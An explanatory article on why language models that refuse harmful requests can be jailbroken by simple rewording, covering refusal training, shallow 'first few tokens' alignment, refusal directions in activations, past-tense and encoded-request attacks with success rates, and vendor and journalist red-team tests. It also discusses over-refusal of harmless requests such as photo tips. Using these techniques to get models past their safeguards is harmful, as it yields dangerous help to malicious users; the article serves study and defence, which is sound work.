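# Why AI models that refuse harmful requests fail under simple rewording, and why such failures are hard to reproduce and prove

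## What does it mean for a model to refuse a request, and to be jailbroken?

A large language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a program that writes text in reply to text. These models learn from enormous collections of writing, so they can produce things their developers don't want them to, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers therefore train them to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to provide what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. At the end of 2025, no generative AI system was immune to this sort of misuse, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office.

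A model can refuse a request without flatly saying "I can't help with that." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, uses the rate of "safe completions" as its main safety measure, meaning replies that stay within the company's policies. A harmless partial answer can count as one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the same model for biological risks, counted outright blocks and also "soft" refusals, which are replies that never address the substance of the question.

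### How a model produces text

A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. *Autoregressive text generation* explains that each round can't start until the previous round's token exists.

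Usually the software picks at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then the probability of picking that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that only two tokens have a real chance of opening the reply, "Sorry" with a score of 3 and "Sure" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "Sorry" about 88% of the time. With the same scores, that figure rises to about 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 73% at a temperature of 2. The chosen token becomes part of the text used to pick the next one, so a different early pick can lead to a very different reply to the same prompt.

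Instead of sampling, the software can always take the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. According to the notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, greedy decoding gives the same response every time, whereas sampling can give many. *Temperature, top-k, and top-p sampling* recommends greedy decoding for debugging and a moderate temperature for open-ended writing. Conversation is open-ended writing, so a chatbot that samples may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Someone who tries often enough may get the rarer response.

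### How refusal training works

A model first goes through a long stage of training on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns from this data without hand-written instructions for each task. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, comes later and works the same way. Developers show the model what they want and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it that determine the scores.

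The simplest method is to train the model on example refusals. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, uses a small training set of 80 harmful requests from a public test collection, answered with eight short refusals in rotation. The set also includes 80 harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers, and training runs through all of it three times. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) takes its safety data from a far larger collection of 330,000 prompts and responses, which people had labelled under 14 categories of harm.

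For each example, the training procedure changes the weights so as to make this quantity smaller:

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. Training makes each token of the example refusal more likely, given the request and the refusal so far. In the toy case above, it makes "Sorry" more likely and "Sure" less likely after requests like the ones in the set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the training examples refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. The other 5% or so still get unsafe responses, even though nobody has tried to disguise them.

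Developers then usually train the model on preferences, comparing several answers to the same request rather than supplying one correct answer. A clear refusal ranks above a dangerous answer, and a useful answer to a harmless question ranks above a needless refusal. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preferences come from people who rate the model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues call the raters' approval a flawed stand-in for good behaviour, since people make mistakes and have biases.

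It isn't clear which training method produces the most robust refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three small open models: training on example answers, training on examples that also reason through the safety decision, and a form of preference training. The choice of method changed how the models compute a refusal internally. No method met all of the researchers' goals, which were refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. Commercial models are much larger, so the details may not carry over, but the researchers warn against assuming that any current method solves the problem.

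This training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests. A bank's website blocks a transfer without the right password, whatever else the customer types, but a language model has no such check. Whether a refusal is the most likely continuation of a request depends on what the model learned from its training examples.

Suppose a publisher of detective novels trains a chatbot to keep the endings secret, using hundreds of versions of "Who did it?", each paired with a polite refusal. A reader asks who the murderer is in the publisher's latest book, and the chatbot declines to say. The reader then asks for a library catalogue entry that lists every character and what becomes of them. The chatbot writes the entry, which reveals the murderer. Answering either request would give away the ending, but only the first resembles the examples in the refusal training. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues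 report that users can sometimes get harmful output from AI models by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Models can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) give the example of a model that refuses to tell a user where to "shoot a good photo", as if the user had asked how to shoot a person. They found that training on refusal statements leads models to rely on superficial cues such as the word "shoot". When they trained models only on the reasons for refusing, false refusals fell and safety stayed comparable.

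Developers test for both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. On OpenAI's tests with the most severe biological requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless biology questions, its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Both scores reflect strong tendencies, but neither reaches 1.

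### The layers of a deployed product

The public rarely uses a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. A refusal can come from the trained model or from other parts of the system.

Another is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's text, usually where the user can't see them. The instructions reach the model as more text, so they too work by shifting probabilities. Developers can rewrite them in minutes, so they are useful for quick fixes. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's safety report for a model from June 2026, describes some poorer responses about suicide and self-harm and some weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic dealt with these largely by changing the system prompt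 of its own website, claude.ai, and left retraining for later. People who use the same model through another company's app, with a different system prompt, may not get that fix. The system prompt can also change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can add text to it to steer the reply if a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware.

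Developers also use safeguard classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The one described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* checks both the user's input and the finished image, and can block either. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast one scans every conversation for biological or cyber topics and passes anything it flags to a slower one, which can block the response. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause a reply partway through while a further check runs.

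A classifier doesn't always produce a visible refusal. When Anthropic released Fable 5, requests that its classifiers flagged were answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that this happened in under 5% of sessions and that users would know when it did. Developers also retune classifiers without changing the main model. A new classifier, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

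The last layer is the account, where developers can warn a user, restrict what the account can do, or suspend it. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk, and it applies tighter limits to users it believes are under 18. Vetted users may get looser limits. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifts some safeguards for the approved organisations that use it. Two people can therefore send identical words to the same model and get different treatment.

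A tester usually sees only the combined result of all the layers. If the publisher's chatbot won't name the murderer, the refusal may come from its training, a line in its system prompt, a classifier or a restriction on the reader's account, and the wording of the reply seldom shows which. If it does name the murderer, every layer has let the answer through. OpenAI tells the private firms that attack its safeguards which stage blocked them, but it doesn't give ordinary customers this feedback.

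### How testers count jailbreaks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which a judge decides that the jailbreak worked. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a rate of 86% for a model without classifiers and 4.4% with the company's first-generation classifiers.

An attack success rate means little without knowing which layers of defense were active and where the attacks came from. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every request the model didn't refuse counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rates are 8.5% and 41%. But OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers, so the product customers use is harder to jailbreak. The fixed set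 of attacks also came from automated attackers designed to beat earlier GPT models, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, at a disadvantage. Results also depend on what counts as a pass. In another OpenAI test, the model passes only if it resists all *n* attacks, a much stricter standard than the average over single attempts.

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Anthropic uses its own models to grade responses, and people check the grades. In the publisher's case, a simple rule might search each reply for the murderer's name. That rule would count a reply that merely lists all nine suspects as a failure, though a human reader wouldn't.

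A jailbreak matters more if it works on many kinds of request. The catalogue trick may work for one novel and nothing else, whereas a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. For example, the same opening paragraph might get the chatbot to reveal the ending of any book and the firm's unpublished sales figures. Companies define universal jailbreaks differently. OpenAI describes them as jailbreaks that work on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Anthropic is most concerned about those that extract detailed and accurate information for most questions within one domain, despite the safeguards. Neither company expects to eliminate universal jailbreaks, but both say they aim to make them slow and costly to find or use.

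### The usual dispute

Arguments about jailbreaks tend to follow a pattern. Someone posts a failure, perhaps soon after a model comes out. GAO mentions researchers who said they got past a new system's safeguards one day after its release. Other people try the same words, and some get a refusal. The developer then says that the failure is real, that it is real but minor, that it is already fixed, or that staff couldn't reproduce it. Reproducing a failure means getting the same failure again under stated conditions, whether the tester is the same or different.

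Everyone in such an argument may be reporting honestly, since the random picks, the system prompt, or the classifier running that day may have differed. Companies also don't agree on what "minor" means. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working with others in the industry on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the whole course of an attack so that its staff can repeat it. At a minimum, that means a transcript, the full text of the conversation in order.

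## Why does a model that refuses a plain request answer the same request reworded?

The publisher's chatbot keeps the murderer's name secret when a reader asks for it directly, but gives it away in a catalogue entry. Some of the explanations researchers have offered for such failures concern what training rewards, others what happens inside a model as it writes, and one the requests themselves. Most of the direct evidence comes from small models whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can't look inside a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra.

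### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a prominent hypothesis and added that the specific reasons for these failures were not well understood.

One cause is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals usually don't conflict, but a user can word a request so that they do. Suppose a publisher has trained its chatbot not to reveal how a book ends, and a reader asks for a cheerful limerick about the ending. Training has also taught the chatbot to follow harmless instructions, such as requests for limericks. A refusal would keep the ending secret but ignore the instruction. Whether the chatbot refuses depends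 on which part of its training has the stronger effect on the next token.

The other cause, mismatched generalization, is that refusal training covers a much narrower range of text than the early training from which a model learns languages, codes and document formats. The chatbot may read Welsh well even though every refusal example was in English. If a reader asks in Welsh for the murderer's name, the chatbot may understand the question but fail to refuse it.

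To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 ways of prompting, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then leading models. The main test used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so both companies could already have trained against them. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to limit randomness and labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

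GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unchanged requests and Claude answered none. The most effective method on GPT-4 got answers to 94% of the requests, and the most effective on Claude, a different method, got answers to 84%. Each model answered every request under at least one method. The researchers then tried their three best methods on 317 new requests that both models had refused in plain form. GPT-4 answered 96% of these under at least one of the three methods, and Claude answered 99%. The labels recorded only whether an answer was on topic, not whether it was accurate or useful, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how harmful the answers were.

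Those models are now more than three years old, so their success rates are out of date, but the comparisons that isolate a cause are still useful. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests when told to open its answer with an agreeable phrase, but only 6% when told to open with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when given rules against the usual wording of refusals, and none when those rules were reversed. The extra instructions therefore worked because of what they asked for, and not merely because they made the prompt longer or stranger. The sample was only 32 requests, however, so 22% is seven answers and 6% is two.

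The most telling evidence for the coverage gap came from requests written in a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, answered 3% and gave unclear replies to 91%, mostly because it couldn't decode the text. The more capable model was therefore easier to jailbreak with encoded requests, as one would expect if abilities had grown faster than the coverage of refusal training. Role-play prompts, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

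Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt in the test and even refused a harmless request framed as a role-play. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model specifically against role-play, and that the training hadn't carried over to other kinds of rewording.

They concluded that larger models alone wouldn't solve the problem, because more data doesn't remove a conflict between goals, and each new ability is one more thing for refusal training to cover. Refusals can still improve, as GPT-6 Astra's better results on OpenAI's jailbreak tests suggest. But if they are right, some gaps will remain, and new ones will open as models learn to do more.

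The account has two weaknesses. The researchers had no access to the models' weights or training data, so they could confirm their ideas only indirectly, as they acknowledged. Almost any jailbreak is also easy to attribute to one cause or the other after the fact. The limerick request, for instance, might succeed because the instruction conflicts with the refusal, or because the refusal training contained no limericks. Telling the two apart requires some way of observing what happens inside the model.

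### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at which part of an answer safety training changes. They compared open models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families with the "base" versions of the same models, which had not yet had safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer, and measured at every position in the answer how differently the two versions would continue:

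$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and each $\pi$ is a model's set of probabilities for the next token. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the model without safety training would have.

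A little arithmetic shows why such a model can still look safe. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the chance that a model opens its reply with "Sure" to 0.1% but leaves a 90% chance of a harmful answer after "Sure". A tester who sends the plain request will see a harmful answer about once in 1,100 tries. If some rewording makes "Sure" the likely opening, the same model will give a harmful answer most of the time.

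Two further experiments support this reading. The safety-trained Llama model began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with an apology and "I cannot" and let it continue. The share of requests that the base Llama answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model with no refusal training could therefore seem almost as safe as a trained one if its answers began with the right words.

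The researchers also did the reverse by starting the safety-trained Llama model's reply with the beginning of a harmful answer. Its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42.1% when they supplied five tokens, and to 57.0% when they supplied 40.

The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse, so the model never sees a refusal in the middle of an answer. Preference training scores answers the model produces, and if those nearly always open with a refusal, there is almost nothing to correct later in the answer.

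A chat user usually can't write the model's first words, but they can word a request to make a different opening likely, as Wei and colleagues did with their agreeable phrase. Chance can also change the opening, because sampling sometimes picks "Sure" even when "Sorry" is more likely. Qi and colleagues got the Llama model to give harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests by varying the sampling settings without changing the wording.

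If shallow training causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. The researchers trained the Llama model further on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate at which it went on to answer harmfully fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. But attacks that add a computer-generated string to the end of a request still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. This suggests that the first few words of an answer matter a great deal, but that some jailbreaks must also work in another way.

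*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely training makes the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, a common form of preference training scored 3.3 on this measure, averaged across three models, while a version that presented the training examples in stages scored 9.0. The shallowness therefore comes from particular training methods and isn't inevitable. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small open models, found that interfering with the first half of a response was enough to break refusal, while interfering with the second half had almost no effect. The first half is much longer than a few tokens, but this still places the decision near the start.

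The model processes the whole request before it picks its first token, so whatever makes "Sorry" likely after one wording and "Sure" likely after another must arise during that processing.

### A refusal signal inside the model

A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for harmful requests tend to be in one region and those for harmless requests in another, the direction between the two regions may represent harmfulness.

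Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the activations that controls refusal in 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. When they removed the component along the resulting direction, the models answered many harmful requests that they normally refused. Strengthening that component made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

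The same study suggests how a change of wording can prevent a refusal. The researchers took one string of computer-generated text that worked as a jailbreak on a small Qwen model and added it to 128 harmful requests. The refusal signal dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. The researchers then examined eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the signal. Attention heads are parts of the model that draw information from earlier tokens. With the jailbreak text present, these heads drew more on the added text and less on the harmful request, so the request had less influence on the refusal signal even though it was still there in full.

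Arditi and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from one string on one model. They also warn that the result may not hold for proprietary models, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the first demonstration was in English.

### How later work changed the picture

Later researchers found that more than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for these directions rather than computing one from averages. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found ranges of directions spanning up to five dimensions. Some were independent, meaning that cancelling one barely changed how strongly another showed up in the model's activity. The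 researchers also showed that text alone can affect these extra directions, by generating additions to prompts that weakened one of them. These additions worked as jailbreaks 36% of the time.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, partly reconcile the two findings. They computed directions for 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond its abilities. Typical pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. In the Gemma model, each pushed refusals above 90% for harmful and harmless requests alike. The style of the refusals differed, with some giving a legal disclaimer and others a short expression of confusion. The directions seem to share a core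 that acts like a single control for refusing more or less. Joad and colleagues tested three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights and make no claim about much larger ones.

A model's signal for harm is partly separate from its signal for refusal, which matters for understanding rewording. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read the activations of open models at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that begin the model's turn. Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse.

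Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals do different things by taking harmless instructions and adding a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". For some jailbreaks, the harm signal stayed strong while the refusal signal fell, which means the model answered requests it still represented as harmful.

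Other jailbreaks affect the refusal and harm signals differently. *HARC* (2026) compares three well-known types. A role-play persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Disguising the request as a programming task weakened both, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one. Prompts rewritten by another AI model lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active. This last result is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which a model refuses because it detects harm.

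Both signals came back strongly once the model was writing its answer to the role-play and rewritten prompts, but too late to stop the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that the harm signal grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn and read the activations there. In Kwon's experiments, the harm signal was as strong for requests the model answered because of a forced opening as for requests it refused. These results help explain why the first few words have so much influence. The information needed for a refusal is often present later on, but it has little effect once an answer has begun.

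If all successful jailbreaks shared one internal feature, developers could watch for it. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations at the end of a prompt whether the jailbreak would succeed. On types of attack they had seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

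The researchers then left one type of attack out of the training and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. This held for both linear probes, which look for a single direction, and more flexible ones. The flexible probes were better at steering the models' behaviour, which suggests that a single direction misses part of what matters. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt, but they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes couldn't detect.

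It is also hard to trace a model's weakness to one type of rewording to particular parts of the model. *ASGuard* (2025) studies models that answer harmful requests when they are put in the past tense. The researchers found attention heads that were active only when the attack succeeded. Switching these heads off lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13%, compared with 1 to 2% for the same number of random heads. Rescaling the heads' activity instead lowered the rate from 42% to 13%. But rescaling ten unrelated heads also lowered it, to 25%, so much of the effect wasn't specific to the heads they had identified.

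### When the words don't show who is asking

Answering a reworded request is not always a malfunction, because the rewording sometimes produces a request that many people have good reason to make. A librarian may need a catalogue entry that says what happens to each character, and the chatbot cannot distinguish the librarian from a reader hunting for spoilers who sends the same text. It also cannot tell whether a question about poisons comes from a student, a novelist or a poisoner.

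Suppose a fraction $q$ of the people who send a certain text would misuse the answer, that each misuse does harm $H$, and that each honest person gains a benefit $B$. Answering does more good than harm if

$$(1-q)\,B > q\,H$$

If one in 100 people who send a request is malicious, answering is worthwhile as long as the harm from answering that person is less than 99 times the benefit to each honest sender. A model that sees only the text can't tell which sender is malicious, so an attacker who learns to write like a novelist gets the same answer as a novelist. Further training can make the model refuse everyone who sends that request or give them all a vaguer answer, but either change makes it less useful to honest users.

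In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material common in fireworks. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering calculation but refused the other, which was slightly more suggestive of wrongdoing. The researchers blamed refusal training, because it taught the model to judge the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise.

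Yuan and colleagues address the ambiguity problem by judging the answer instead of the request. In the inequality above, a model may be unable to estimate $q$ from the text, but it can often estimate $H$ from the answer it is about to write. A broad overview of how car thieves operate does little harm whoever reads it, while detailed instructions may do a lot. They therefore trained models with a reward of $r = h \times s$, where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ is how well it keeps to the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is or innocent the request sounded. In a controlled comparison, this training improved safety on requests with both good and bad uses and kept it about the same on openly malicious ones.

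Context can also help a model estimate $q$. A request may look different if the user threatened someone in an earlier message, or if it comes from an organisation the developer has vetted. So the ambiguity argument applies fully only to a model that sees a single message and nothing else, and it matters most for answers that could do moderate harm. If an answer could help someone kill thousands of people, a developer can justify refusing everyone.

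Judging severity has proved difficult in practice, however. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 sets of requests. Each set contained a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. Small changes in the wording of an ambiguous request often changed a model's answer from safe to unsafe or the reverse. General answers were not always safe either, because they can still reveal a weak point or a useful mechanism. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that.

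The same tests suggest that models still respond to how a request looks on the surface. They were most consistently safe on requests for plans and procedures, where the danger is obvious, and much less so on requests to explain or troubleshoot something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own, so the exact scores should be read with some caution. But the pattern matches Kim and Kim's finding about the word "shoot", and it shows that a model that relies on surface cues will also answer some harmful requests that lack them.

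### Which explanation fits which failure

The two explanations make different predictions. If a rewording works because goals compete, the harm signal should stay strong while the refusal signal falls, and reversing the added instructions should bring the refusal back. The role-play results in *HARC* fit the first prediction, and Wei and colleagues' results with reversed rules fit the second. If a rewording works because refusal training never covered that kind of text, the harm signal should be weak, as it was for requests disguised as programming tasks, and training on one unfamiliar form should leave the model vulnerable to others. No one has shown that the two causes generally produce these signal patterns, and the prompts rewritten by another AI model fit neither pattern.

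The finding about first words is compatible with both causes because it concerns a later step. Whatever weakens the refusal signal, what the user receives depends on whether the response opens with a refusal. Unlike the other accounts, this finding explains why the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next, and why a model that has begun a harmful answer so often finishes it.

If ambiguity causes these failures, they should persist even in a model that detects harm perfectly, and they should occur mostly on requests that honest people also make. Reducing them should also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Astra's biology scores are at least consistent with this, since its safety on the most severe requests rose while its score on harmless questions fell slightly. But ambiguity can't explain why a model answers an openly malicious request written in a computer encoding,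 because anyone who decodes the request can see what the sender wants.

Some failures fit several explanations. A model may answer a harmful request in the past tense because its refusal training contained few examples in that form, or because the request resembles a history student's question about how people did something. If the cause is missing examples, developers can add them with few side effects, but if it is the resemblance, adding them will also teach the model to refuse history students.

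## How often do simple rewordings work?

Rewording a request in the past tense is one of the simplest jailbreaks that researchers have measured. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to turn 100 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm into questions about how people had done such things in the past. They tried each request up to 20 times, with a new rewording each time, and ran the models at a temperature of 1 so that both the rewordings and the replies varied. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any reply was unsafe.

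With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, gave unsafe answers to 1% of the plain requests and 88% of the reworded ones. The rate for reworded requests was 65% and 73% with two other judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, rewording raised the rate from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

Retries account for only part of the rise, since GPT-4o answered 57% of the requests on the first reworded try. If a rewording has the same chance $p$ of working on every try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries works is

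$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.57$ and $k = 20$, this comes to more than 99.99%, yet the rewording never worked on GPT-4o for 12 of the 100 requests. So the chance of success must have varied a lot between requests. For most of the models, the rewording worked on nearly every request about hacking or fraud, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the last three kinds of request contain more telltale words, which would fit Kim and Kim's finding about the word "shoot". Very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, also failed more often.

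The researchers then repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The rewording's success rate on GPT-4o was 61%, lower than for the past tense but far above the 1% for plain requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was only 5%. The experiment can't show whether the difference between tenses comes from gaps in the refusal training or from questions about history looking innocent, though retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense examples nearly stopped the past-tense rewording from working on that model.

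A comparison with an older jailbreak suggests that developers had been fixing the attacks they knew about. Computer-generated strings published by other researchers still worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. According to the same judge, the past-tense rewording worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, didn't do much better. The rewording worked on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview. These rates probably overstate the harm, because many of the answers were less specific than an attacker would want. Some gave general advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself. The filter OpenAI had put in front of these models blocked an average of 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, although nobody had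 designed the rewordings to get past it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI's own jailbreak tests included the past-tense rewording, and OpenAI ran them on Anthropic's models as part of an exchange between the two companies. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the results. The tests had 60 questions on prohibited topics, each in about 20 variations, including translations and added instructions meant to distract the model. An automated grader scored how harmful each reply was. The main score covered only the most harmful tenth of the results, so many easy refusals couldn't offset a few bad failures.

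The reasoning models (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini) resisted most attempts, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without reasoning first, failed much more often. Putting the request in the past tense was the most effective rewording against the two Claude models. It worked less well on o3 and much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Older techniques, such as well-known role-play prompts, had mostly stopped working on Claude.

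One of the failures that OpenAI lists shows how hard such cases are to classify. Asked how people had promoted racism in the past, both Claude models described segregation laws, propaganda and biased schooling, and added that knowing this history helps people counter racism. A school textbook covers much of the same material. In a clearer failure, OpenAI's own o4-mini gave detailed advice on deceiving a health inspector because the question asked what restaurant owners used to do. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from the grader's mistakes.

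Both Claude models also answered a few of the questions without any rewording. They sometimes resisted requests in less common languages only because they didn't understand them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had with encoded text in Wei and colleagues' tests. This protection disappears when the next model learns the language.

Reasoning didn't always help. In another test, the model had to act as a maths tutor and guide students without giving away the answer, while the students used ordinary language to try to persuade it to do so. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did better than the larger Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on.

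For its half of the exchange, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, often in long simulated conversations. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than expected to comply with clearly harmful requests, according to International Business Times UK in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan Terror Attacks and Attempted Blackmail*. Sometimes a few retries or a thin pretext was enough to make them comply. VentureBeat summarized both companies' results and reported that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well. Both companies had relaxed some safeguards outside the models to let the tests run, so the results apply more to the models than to the products built on them.

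### A news organization's test

o4-mini did well in OpenAI's jailbreak tests and badly in a test by journalists a few months later. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that used one fixed piece of text, which the reporters did not publish. They put it into a short conversation just before a question that the model would normally refuse.

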